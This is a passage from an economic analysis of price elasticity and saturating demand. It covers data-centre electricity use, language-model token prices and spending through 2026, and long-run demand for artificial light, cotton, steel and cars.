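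Even if the higher estimate is right and electricity use doubled during the 2010s, the number of instances grew 6.5-fold, so the energy used per instance would still have fallen by about two thirds. Electricity use may not have stayed flat, but there is little doubt that it grew much more slowly than computing. The omission of manufacturing is harder to answer. The number of servers rose only slightly, which suggests that the amount of hardware in data centres also grew slowly, though a count of servers misses the growth in storage.

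### The rise since 2017

American data centres' electricity use began rising again in 2017. In the table below, the American figures come from Berkeley Lab's reports. The world figures up to 2018 come from Masanet's team, and the later ones come from the IEA.

| Year | United States (TWh) | World (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 61 | |
| 2010 | | 194 |
| 2014–16 | about 60 a year | |
| 2018 | 76 | 205 |
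| 2024 | 192 | 415 |
| 2025 | | 485 |
| 2030, projected | 649 | about 950 |

Electricity use by American data centres more than tripled between 2016 and 2024, when it reached 4.7 per cent of the country's total. Worldwide, data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those focused on AI used 50 per cent more. In 2025, data centres accounted for slightly more than 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity use.

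AI is the largest cause of the growth in electricity use, but it did not end the plateau by itself. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that American servers' electricity use rose from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 100 TWh in 2023. AI servers with graphics chips used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. Conventional servers' use doubled to nearly 60 TWh and accounts for about two fifths of the increase. Rottenberg and colleagues attribute the faster growth since 2017 to cloud computing, online video and social media as well as AI.

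Chips kept improving. The IEA reports that the leading AI processors have been delivering 30 to 40 per cent more calculation per watt each year, which cuts the energy per calculation by 23 to 29 per cent a year. That is at least as fast as the 20 per cent annual fall in energy per instance that Koomey reports for the plateau years. Smith and colleagues conclude that demand for computation grew enough to more than cancel these gains.

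Some of the other savings were running out. A company can move out of an inefficient server room only once, and by 2023 large shared facilities already accounted for almost 80 per cent of American server electricity. Overhead still made up 31 per cent of data centre electricity in 2024, but even eliminating all of it would offset less than two years of growth at the rates Smith and colleagues give for 2025 and 2026 (22 and 29 per cent).

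Utilisation may even have got worse. Companies that run AI models for the public need enough servers for the busiest moments, so many sit idle for much of the day. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030, servers answering users' requests will do only about 20 per cent of the work they could, while the previous report assumed 40 per cent. Both figures are based on conversations with industry experts, and there are almost no measurements to confirm them.

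The contrast between efficiency and total use is sharpest for AI. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, because of better software as well as better chips. AI's electricity use would have fallen steeply if people had kept doing the same tasks, but more people started using AI, and for tasks that need more energy. Generating a video, reasoning at length or carrying out a task in many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

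The IEA also calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. Using AI for this existing task would add little to the total, which fits Jevons's view that the endless growth comes from new applications.

The IEA calls it the Jevons paradox when cheaper AI leads to wider use. That is reasonable for advances that reduce the computation a task needs, because they save chips as well as power, but much less convincing for savings of electricity alone. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including the computers. Running one kilowatt continuously for five years takes about 44,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $4,400 at 10 cents each. Even if a new cooling system cut the power bill by a quarter, computing would get only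 a few per cent cheaper, and customers would hardly notice. Most of the growth in electricity use must therefore have other causes, such as cheaper calculation and models that can do more.

Forecasts for the rest of the decade vary widely. Berkeley Lab's range for American data-centre use in 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5 to 15.3 per cent of the country's electricity. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from an American electricity research institute, gives a similar 9 to 17 per cent. But the IEA's 2025 report, which used a method much like Berkeley Lab's, gives only about 430 TWh. Shortages of memory chips and long waits for grid connections are holding back construction, so current electricity use probably understates demand for computing.

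### How long efficiency kept pace

In the United States, efficiency gains kept pace with the growth of computing from about 2008 to 2016. Worldwide, if Masanet's team is right, they did so from about 2010 to 2017. Both periods lasted less than a decade, and electricity use grew rapidly after them and, at least in the United States, before. People who expected the current trend to continue were wrong both times. Use did not double again by 2011 after the early doubling, and it did not stay flat until 2020 after the flat years. Both had been open questions at the time, according to slides on the Environmental Law Institute's website that review Berkeley Lab's reports.

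The amount of computation can multiply for years while the energy and materials it uses hardly change, and then that use can triple within a decade. Evidence that people or machines would want more computation is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity or hardware they would want, unless it comes with an estimate of how quickly the energy and material needed for each calculation will fall.

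A machine that wanted ever more computation could do several times as much without using more electricity if it started with data centres as wasteful as those typical of 2010. But much of the saving in the 2010s came from filling idle servers and fixing poor cooling. A machine that already ran its data centres efficiently would have little such waste to remove, so it could add computation without using more electricity only as fast as it could improve its chips and software.

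## Language model tokens, 2023 to 2026: usage against spending

Sales of language models are more direct evidence of how buyers respond to price than electricity totals are, because the people who use AI rarely see the power bill. Companies sell access to these models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Since 2023, the price of tokens and the number people use have both changed much faster than the price and use of computers ever did.

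### What a token costs

A business that builds a language model into its software sends text to the company that runs the model and pays for each token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of token with separate prices. Input tokens are the text the customer sends, and output tokens are the model's reply. Reasoning tokens are the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they reply. Cached tokens are input that the company has already processed for an earlier request and kept, so it can charge much less for them.

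Output costs more than input because a model processes a whole prompt in one pass but generates its reply one token at a time. For the median model, an output token costs three times as much as an input token. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. In 2025, its customers paid on average about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. At $1 and $3 per million, a request with 10,000 tokens of input and a 1,000-token reply costs 1.3 cents.

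The most expensive tenth of models cost at least 50 times as much as the cheapest tenth. Much of this gap is between closed models, which only the developer and its partners can sell, and open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores. Closed models mostly keep their launch price until a successor replaces them, so AI gets cheaper mainly when new models arrive.

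### The price of a fixed ability

Token prices are therefore a poor guide to how much cheaper AI has become. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

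The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly sales on OpenRouter and found that the quality-adjusted price fell by about 70 per cent a year, or 3.3-fold. Epoch AI counts the cheapest way to reach a given score even if few customers use it, which may explain part of the difference.

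Buyers used much of the saving to get better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token hardly changed during 2025, while the typical token came from a much more capable model, with the median score on an index of test results rising from 0.30 to 0.44. Customers who insisted on the best model paid more. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites the MIT study's finding that the cost of running the leading models on tests rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because each generation is larger and reasons for longer.

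Translation seems to have stopped needing better models, much as payroll stopped needing better computers. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of programming tokens halves in about nine weeks as developers move to newer models, while its share of translation tokens does not fall at all. Demirer and colleagues found that translation customers mostly choose models with low test scores and pay only $0.17 per million input tokens.

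### Estimates from price differences

To measure the response to price, Demirer and colleagues needed cases where the price changed and the product stayed the same. They found them among open models, because several companies, called providers, often sell access to the same model at different prices. Their data contain 32,539 observations, each recording how many tokens one provider sold of one model on one day. They fitted an equation of this form:

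log(tokens) = −*e* × log(price) + terms for speed, delay and context length + fixed terms

Here *e* is the price elasticity, and context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The fixed terms absorb differences that have nothing to do with price. The estimate depends on which of them the equation includes:

| Fixed terms | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
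| Each date and each model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each date, and each provider of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimate of 0.55 is too low because better models cost more and also attract more customers, which hides part of the effect of price. Adding a term for each model removes that bias. The estimate in the bottom row also accounts for daily changes in each model's popularity and for providers that are consistently better at running a particular model. Its standard error gives a plausible range of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be above or below one.

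Even if the elasticity for a single provider is exactly 1.11, the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. Suppose ten providers sell equal amounts of a model, and one of them cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 11 per cent more. If nine tenths of its extra sales come from the other nine providers, total sales rise by only about 0.1 per cent. If all ten make the same cut, none takes customers from the others, and total sales rise by about 1 per cent. The market-wide elasticity in this example is therefore 0.11, a tenth of the elasticity for a single provider.

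Some of the measured response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers. Many customers let the software choose a provider, and it favours low prices.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects" in the short run. They add that demand may respond much more over several years, because firms take time to decide whether and how to use language models. Their method could not detect such a response, because the fixed terms absorb any growth that all providers of a model share. If a year of falling prices brought in thousands of new customers to all of them, the estimate of 1.11 would not change. That estimate describes how customers choose between sellers in a given week, while the argument about machines depends on what happens over decades.

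When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the most capable models, in February 2025, almost all of its sales replaced sales of the previous version. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, took few sales from other models and seems to have added to the total. This suggests that some unmet demand depended more on a lower price than on a better model, although Demirer and colleagues looked only at the weeks around each release, when other things were changing too.

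*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a supervised student paper from New York University, gives a lower estimate, with an average elasticity of 0.78. It covers 27 weeks of OpenRouter sales up to February 2026. Individual models almost never changed price, so Lisk combined them into 20 groups, such as one company's flagship models or its cheap ones, and estimated how each group's sales responded to its average price.

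That figure depends on Lisk's guess that the whole market was twice as large as OpenRouter's sales. If it was only 1.5 times as large, the elasticity rises to 1.10. Here too, customers who leave one group mostly move to another. Using Lisk's coefficients, a 1 per cent cut in every price at once would raise OpenRouter's total by only about 0.1 per cent. But Lisk's model fixes OpenRouter's share of the market in advance, so the threefold growth in OpenRouter's tokens during the study does not affect the result. Like the estimate of 1.11, the 0.78 is mainly evidence about competition between products.

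### The GPT-5.6 discounts

The response was much larger in July and August 2026, when OpenRouter's customers could use two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at a heavy discount. OpenRouter reported a 13.8-fold rise in token use during the discounts.

Some of the gain probably came from rival models, because developers on OpenRouter can switch models by editing one line of code. The discounts are therefore better evidence that developers care about relative prices than that they use more AI overall when tokens are cheaper.

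Use after the discounts ended is harder to interpret. OpenRouter reported that average daily use was higher than during the discounts, though mostly because of a few very large users. Some customers may have found lasting new uses. Others may have stayed after the price rose because of the same inertia that stops customers moving to a cheaper product. Luna's price also did not return to its old level. The venture capitalist Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that OpenAI cut it by 80 per cent at the end of July.

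### Tokens and dollars in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. By June 2026, cheaper tokens seemed to lead reliably to higher spending, but spending grew more slowly that autumn.

EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives OpenRouter's figures for token use and spending, excluding free models. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, token use rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold. In the last four weeks of that period, token use was 39 per cent higher than in the previous four weeks, while spending was flat.

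OpenRouter also calculates an elasticity from these figures. It was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third, and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November. Demand was still elastic at 1.2, though Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero".

An elasticity of 5.5 would mean that halving the price multiplies use by 45. The figure is probably this high because use and spending were growing at almost the same rate, so the average price was falling only slightly. The calculation treats all the growth in use as a response to that small fall, including growth from new customers and better models. When the average price began to fall quickly in the autumn, the same calculation would have given a much lower number even if customers were just as responsive as before. The drop from 5.5 to 1.2 is therefore poor evidence that customers became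 less responsive to price.

The estimated elasticity also depends on the choice of price index, as it did with computers. If falling prices caused all the growth in OpenRouter's spending between January and mid-November, the elasticity was about 2.2 based on OpenRouter's average price per token, about 1.9 based on Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall in the price of a fixed ability, and about 3 based on the slower fall found by Zhang and colleagues. All three are far above the estimates by Demirer and colleagues and by Lisk because this calculation attributes all the growth to falling prices, whatever its actual causes.

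Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards, tracks AI spending by a different set of businesses. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that token purchases in Ramp's data rose 85-fold between January 2025 and November 2026, while spending rose 29-fold. In a more recent comparison, tokens rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold.

| Series | Tokens | Spending | Spending per token |
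|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, early January to mid-November 2026 | 44-fold | 7.6-fold | down 83% |
| OpenRouter, last four weeks against the four before | up 39% | flat | down 28% |
| Ramp, January 2025 to November 2026 | 85-fold | 29-fold | down 66% |
| Ramp, more recent comparison | 11.1-fold | 4.7-fold | down 58% |

Tunguz calculates an elasticity of 4.3 from the recent Ramp figures, using a price fall of 43 per cent. But if tokens rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, the average price fell by 58 per cent. That gives an elasticity of 2.8, again assuming that the fall in price caused all the growth.

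Ramp's customers also slowed their spending in 2026. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips (2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*) that the businesses using AI the most are slowing their spending the most, and that a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of the work. The heaviest users may be slowing down because they have run out of valuable things to do with more AI, or because they have learned sooner than others how to save money.

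Neither series covers the whole market. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the segment most sensitive to price and ability, since large companies with negotiated contracts buy elsewhere. Card data also miss many of those contracts. Google, which counts tokens across all its products, processed 9.7 trillion a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to Dubach. That is a 330-fold increase, about 49-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. Growth in the second year was still very fast, but the slowdown shows that the rate can drop sharply while prices keep falling.

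The flat spell in OpenRouter spending may already have ended. *State of AI, 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) gives increases of 52-fold in paid tokens and 8.4-fold in spending by late November. Compared with the mid-November figures, this implies spending rose about a tenth in roughly a week. Neither a one-week rise nor four flat weeks is strong evidence of a lasting change.

### An average price that buyers partly choose

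The average price in these series is spending divided by tokens, so it can fall without any seller cutting a price. Suppose a program sends a model a million tokens at $1 per million. Its developer redesigns it so that the model rereads the same text nine more times from the cache, at an eighth of the price. Token use rises tenfold to 10 million and spending rises to $2.13, so the average price falls by 79 per cent. The usual formula gives an elasticity of 1.5, although no seller has changed a price.

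Something like this happened on a large scale in 2026 with the spread of agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. At each step an agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model, so the model processes the same material dozens or even hundreds of times. OpenRouter classifies customers' accounts by behaviour, and the share of tokens sent by agent-like accounts rose from 19 per cent in December 2025 to 79 per cent in November 2026. In October, input made up 99 per cent of these accounts' tokens. On average, an uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one.

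Customers also moved to cheaper models. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31 per cent at the start of December 2025 to 78 per cent in late November 2026, but closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. If a developer moves a task from a closed model to an open one at a tenth of the price and runs it five times as often, token use for that task rises fivefold while spending on it halves.

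The amount of computation per token also varies. A large model performs far more calculations for each token than a small one, and a cached token requires little of the computation that a new one needs. The 44-fold rise on OpenRouter came with a shift towards cached input and cheaper models, so computation probably rose by much less. Token counts could even rise while computation falls, if enough customers switch to small models. They are therefore weaker evidence than the older figures for computing power, which were at least meant to measure a standard operation.

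### Software redesigned to use more tokens

A developer may redesign a program to use more tokens because tokens have become cheap. Instead of asking a model for one answer, the developer can have it plan the work, try several approaches, check the results and start again. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a theoretical paper by Zhang and Zhang from January 2026, calls the result a "Structural Jevons Paradox". Galileo Research (2026) summarises the idea as a "token multiplier".

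Changes in the number of tokens used per task can have a large effect on spending. Total use equals the number of tasks multiplied by tokens per task, so their price elasticities add. Suppose a tenfold price cut leads customers to run five times as many tasks. If tokens per task stay the same, the elasticity is 0.7 and spending halves. If developers also redesign their programs to use four times as many tokens per task, total use rises 20-fold, the elasticity is 1.3 and spending doubles.

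Studies of short-term price changes would miss most of this, because rebuilding a program takes months. The theory could therefore explain why elasticities of about one coexist with such rapid growth. It also matters for the argument about machines, because using more tokens per task means putting more effort into the same purpose, which a machine with a fixed goal could also do.

OpenRouter's data fit the theory in some ways. In December 2025, the average request from an agent's account contained 11 times as many tokens as one from a person's account. By October 2026, it contained 24 times as many, about 86,200 tokens compared with 3,500. Over roughly the same period, the average price agents paid fell from $1.00 to $0.12 per million tokens.

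The timing fits the theory poorly, however. Agents began using more tokens than people did in early February 2026, but a month earlier they were paying more per token than people were. OpenRouter says that only a few companies then had models good enough for agents' work, so better models probably started the boom. Low prices may then have helped it grow, but agents' heavy use of cached tokens also lowered the average price they paid. The data cannot separate these two effects.

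### Rising chip rents and AI companies' revenue

The price of renting chips has risen, which suggests that people are not close to having all the AI they want. If they were, the companies that run AI would need fewer chips, and the price should fall. Tunguz reports that cloud companies specialising in AI charged 48 per cent more for graphics chips in November 2026 than a year earlier, and that one of them, CoreWeave, raised its prices by 30 to 50 per cent when customers renewed their contracts.

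AI companies can sell cheaper tokens even as chips get more expensive if each token needs less chip time. Tunguz mentions smaller models, reuse of past answers and software that sends easy questions to cheap models. Phillips adds another explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war and the industry is charging less than AI costs to provide.

Chip rents allow a rough estimate of how much more computation OpenRouter's growth required. If sellers spent a constant share of their revenue on chips, and chip time became 48 per cent more expensive, then 7.6 times the spending bought about five times as much chip time. That is a large increase for less than a year, but far less than 44-fold. The true figure would be higher if sellers accepted lower profits to win customers, as the talk of a price war suggests.

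High rents reflect AI companies' need for chips to train new models as well as demand from users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. Some of this money is a bet on future customers, so rents could stay high for some time after users have bought as much computing as they want.

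AI companies' revenue is better evidence of what users will pay. According to Tunguz, Anthropic's sales rose 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Tunguz notes that quarterly sales growth jumped from 48 to 132 per cent after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The model reduced the cost of each task, and Tunguz infers an elasticity well above one. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and the use of agents was growing rapidly in the same months. Many customers may have bought it for tasks that no earlier model could do at any price. These sales also came before the autumn slowdown, so they cannot show whether it was temporary.

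### What 2027 could reveal

One explanation for the slowdown is that spending on AI is approaching saturation early. Dubach gives the example of a bank with $2 million budgeted for AI contract review. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but the lower price is unlikely to lead anyone to request a bigger budget. The elasticity is then exactly one. Once the bank has reviewed all its contracts, further price cuts would reduce its bill, and the elasticity would fall below one.

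Alternatively, users may want as much AI as ever, and spending slowed because they are getting it for less. Price cuts and a move to open models would slow spending even if demand for results was growing quickly. A switch to cheaper models can happen only once for each task, like the move from inefficient server rooms to large data centres. But closed models still account for most spending on OpenRouter, so further switching could hold spending down for a good while.

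The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027:

| | Early saturation | Price war and cheaper models |
|---|---|---|
| Token use | Growth slows even though prices keep falling | Growth continues |
| Spending | Stays flat or falls, even after prices settle | Rises again once price cuts and switching slow down |
| Chip rents | Fall as new data centres open | Stay high unless supply catches up |
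| More capable models | Mostly replace older ones | Bring in new spending |

So far the evidence favours a price war and cheaper models. Token use that rises 39 per cent in four weeks would grow about 70-fold in a year at that rate, which does not look like saturation, even allowing for rereading. Rising chip rents also support this explanation, though less clearly. But fixed budgets could also be holding spending down, since many companies set them once a year. If companies have decided, because of low prices, that AI is worth more money, their spending should pick up early in 2027, when the new budgets take effect. If spending stays flat while prices keep falling, the case for early saturation will be much stronger.

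## Lighting and other goods whose demand levelled off

AI companies have sold tokens for only a few years, and electronic computers are less than a century old. Some other goods got cheaper for much longer, so their records show what can happen to demand as prices keep falling. Artificial light is the best comparison because it too became thousands of times cheaper, and the light from every lamp, from candles onwards, can be measured in the same physical unit.

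### Three centuries of British light

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, reconstructed the price and use of light in Britain since 1711. They measured light in lumen-hours. A wax candle gives off about 13 lumens and a 60-watt filament bulb about 700, so the bulb gives as much light in one hour as the candle does in 54. They collected prices and quantities for tallow (the animal fat in cheap candles), gas, kerosene and electricity, some from the accounts of Oxford colleges and the Navy. Then they estimated how much of each fuel people used for lighting and multiplied it by the efficiency of lamps at the time.

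Prices in this table are in year-2000 pounds, and each elasticity is an average for the decade beginning in the year shown. The share of income is price times use, divided by income per person.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Share of income spent on light | Price elasticity | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | 1,300 | 0.9% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
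| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | 0.5% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | 2.0% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | 1.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In 1800, the average person used about as much light each day as a candle gives off in 14 minutes. By 2000, the average person used as much each day as a 60-watt bulb gives off in 51 hours, including the light in offices, shops and streets. Over that period, the price of light fell 3,200-fold and use per person rose about 12,000-fold.

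Demand for light responded most strongly to falling prices in the nineteenth century. The price fell 32-fold and incomes less than doubled, yet use per person rose about 230-fold. In the twentieth century the price fell 100-fold and incomes rose fivefold. If the price and income elasticities had both been one, use per person would have risen about 530-fold, but it rose only 51-fold. The average person spent £64 a year on light in 1900 and £33 in 2000, adjusted for inflation.

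Fouquet and Pearson estimated the separate effects of price and income by fitting a statistical model to every 50-year period from 1715 onwards. For each year, they averaged the results from all the periods that included it. Estimated price elasticity peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s and fell to 0.4 in the 1940s, while income elasticity peaked later, at about 3.5 in the 1890s. The averaging makes the timing imprecise, and the method failed for some periods around 1850 to 1870. It gave income elasticities as low as −10 for those periods, and they excluded these results. They acknowledge that the remaining estimates could also be artefacts of the method, but the raw totals, which don't depend on a model, show the same shift between the two centuries.

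Fouquet and Pearson offer an explanation for why the elasticities rose before they fell. A candle gave enough light to finish the chores. Gas reached most towns by the 1820s, and from the 1860s poorer households could buy kerosene without paying for pipes. Both gave enough light for people to work, study and meet friends after dark, so people wanted much more of it. By about 1950 those activities were part of ordinary life, and cheaper light added less. An elasticity measured early in a product's life can therefore be lower or higher than later ones.

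### Did people always spend the same share of income on light?

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World's Appetite for Light*, reached a different conclusion from much of the same British data, which they combined with recent estimates for other countries. They found that one formula fitted all 17 of their data points:

light per person = 0.0072 × income per person ÷ price of light

According to this formula, people everywhere have spent about 0.72 per cent of their income on light since 1700. Price and income elasticities are both one, and demand shows no sign of levelling off. Tsao, Saunders and colleagues presented the same formula to the World Bank in *Lighting Technologies, Costs & Energy Demand* (2010).

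The formula fits so well partly because light use per person varies 230,000-fold across the data, so an error of a factor of two or three hardly shows on the chart. For Britain, the formula gives about a third of actual light use in 1900 and more than twice actual use in 2000. The figures that Tsao and colleagues used imply that the share of British income spent on light fell from 2.1 per cent in 1900 to 1.0 per cent in 1950 and 0.3 per cent in 2000. A formula with one elasticity for three centuries averages a period when demand responded strongly with a period when it responded weakly.

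The two teams also disagree about how efficient British lamps were in 2000. Fouquet and Pearson assumed an average of 25 lumens per watt, while Tsao and colleagues thought this left out too many fluorescent tubes and used 54. The higher figure roughly doubles the estimate of how much light people used, but it also roughly halves the estimated price of that light, so the decline in the share of income spent on light is unchanged.

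The constant share works better as a rough comparison between countries. Americans in 2001 used about 3,200 times as much light per person as people without mains electricity did in 1999, yet the two groups spent fairly similar shares of income on it, about 0.7 and 1.2 per cent. Tsao and colleagues say they cannot rule out a slight decline in the share as people get richer, and the British record suggests a larger one.

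Whichever team is right, lighting does not support claim C, that a good's share of all resources rises without limit as it gets cheaper. The teams disagree about whether the share stayed the same or fell. Light became thousands of times cheaper and people found it useful for nearly everything they did indoors, but it did not take much more than 2 per cent of British incomes in any year in the table.

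### How much light could a person use?

Tsao and colleagues also asked where demand for light might eventually level off. They treated each person's light use as the product of three factors: the brightness of the surroundings, the hours of use, and the lit area that the person does not share with others.

Hours of lighting use are the closest to a limit. Someone who is awake and indoors for 16 hours a day can use light for 5,840 hours a year, and most people need darkness to sleep. Keeping the lights on around the clock would add only 50 per cent to those hours.

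Indoor lighting could get brighter. Modern offices have about 500 lumens per square metre, which is enough for most people to see what they are doing. An overcast day outdoors provides about 5,000, which people find comfortable, while a bright sunny day provides about 30,000, which makes people want sunglasses. People might therefore choose ten times as much indoor light if it cost nothing.

The area people light has the most room to grow. The light Americans used in 2001 could have lit about 46 square metres per person at office brightness for every waking hour. New American houses had 27 square metres per person in 1950 and 78 in 2000, and people could also light more gardens, streets and parks. Tsao and colleagues think the limit on area could be anywhere from close to the current level to 100 times higher.

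The eye therefore limits how much brightness people can use, but that limit is high. Singer, in *LEDs promise brighter future, not necessarily greener*, reports Tsao's remark that nobody has established a standard for how much light is enough. British demand became less responsive to price long before brightness reached the eye's limit. People could have lit their rooms as brightly as a cloudy afternoon, but most chose not to.

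### After LEDs

Light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which use far less electricity than filament bulbs, are a test of the constant-share formula. If people always spend the same share of income on light, the energy they use for it depends only on their income and the price of energy. More efficient lamps then save no energy, because people spend the whole saving on more light. Tsao and colleagues projected in 2010 that the world's light use could grow tenfold by 2030 and the energy used for it could double, though they also described a second scenario in which demand levels off and LEDs save energy.

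In the United States, energy use for lighting has followed the second scenario so far. The Department of Energy's (DOE) *2015 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization* estimates that lighting used 641 TWh, about 385 TWh of it in homes and commercial buildings. DOE later found that lighting in those buildings used 244 TWh in 2020, 37 per cent less than in 2015. Home lighting alone fell by nearly half, to 76 TWh, according to Electrical Contractor's *Lighting Revolution in Two Graphs*, and LEDs by then made up 48 per cent of the lamps in homes. Incomes and population both grew over those years, so the formula would have predicted a small rise.

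Five years is a short time, however, and new uses of light have tended to arrive over decades. The 2020 survey also left out streets and other outdoor spaces, where Tsao and colleagues expected some of the new uses. Artificial light at night grew by 34 per cent worldwide between 2014 and 2022, or about 4 per cent a year, according to satellite measurements described by Big Think. A tenfold rise over 20 years would need 12 per cent a year. The satellites miss most indoor light, however. The largest national increases were in China and India, while European countries dimmed their lights within months when energy prices rose (Inside Lighting, 2026).

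It is also unclear how much cheaper light has become for buyers. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* gives a British price of £2.15 per million lumen-hours in 2023, in 2000 prices, only slightly below Fouquet and Pearson's £2.50 for 2000. This is probably because more expensive electricity offset most of the savings from better lamps. British buyers have therefore had little reason to use more light, so their response to LEDs is weak evidence of what they would do if light became ten times cheaper again.

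Fouquet (2026), in *A historical perspective on energy innovation*, concludes that rebound effects have tended to shrink as economies develop. In earlier work on heating, transport and lighting, Fouquet found the same general pattern, but with interruptions when a new technology brought in poorer customers or offered richer ones something new.

### Cotton, steel and cars

The economist James Bessen found a similar decline in three American industries while studying a different question, why automation first created factory jobs and later destroyed them. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, estimated how the price elasticity of demand changed in each industry:

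| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Employment is useful evidence because it follows spending. In Bessen's model, competition keeps the price of cloth equal to the cost of the labour in it, so the number of workers equals total spending on cloth divided by the wage. Cheaper cloth therefore increases employment as long as demand is elastic. During the nineteenth century, the amount of cotton cloth each American textile worker produced rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans consumed 100 times as much, so the mills needed more workers. Later, productivity kept rising but demand grew little. Employment in the main branch of the textile industry fell from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused part of the later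 decline.

Bessen explains the change with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1844. Buyers have many possible uses for a good, and each use is worth a different amount to them. A first set of clothes is worth a lot, and cotton curtains are worth less. People buy cloth for every use that is worth more than the price, and the rest are latent uses. The elasticity at price *p* is then:

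elasticity = *p* × *f(p)* ÷ (1 − *F(p)*)

Here *f(p)* is the density of uses worth *p*, and 1 − *F(p)* is the share of uses worth more than *p*, which people already pay for. When the price is high, people pay for very few uses, so even a few more are a large percentage increase. When the price is low, people already pay for nearly all uses, so few remain to be added.

A simple case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the average use is worth £1 and values follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The formula then reduces to an elasticity equal to the price in pounds:

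| Price | Share of uses that people pay for | Elasticity | Spending per possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | 2% | 4 | 7p |
| £1 | 37% | 1 | 37p |
| 10p | 90% | 0.1 | 9p |
| 1p | 99% | 0.01 | 1p |

Bessen proves that elasticity also drops from above one to below one as price falls if values follow a normal, lognormal or uniform distribution. He used the lognormal for his estimates, and it closely fitted the history of all three products. But a lognormal curve makes elasticity fall with price whatever the data, so the close fit is better evidence for the model than the fall in elasticity. Lighting fits the model less well because its elasticity rose for decades before it fell. Bessen acknowledges that new products can change the range of uses, and gas and kerosene did roughly that for light.

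The model's more important assumption is that the total number of uses is finite, which means demand must level off at some price. Suppose instead that every time the price falls tenfold, the number of uses worth paying for rises 13.5-fold, and that this never stops. The elasticity is then 1.13 at every price, and spending keeps rising as the price falls. The growth of computers' share of American capital between 1945 and 2000 implies the same elasticity on average. So whether demand saturates in the model depends on whether people run out of low-value uses.

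### Uses of computing that have already levelled off

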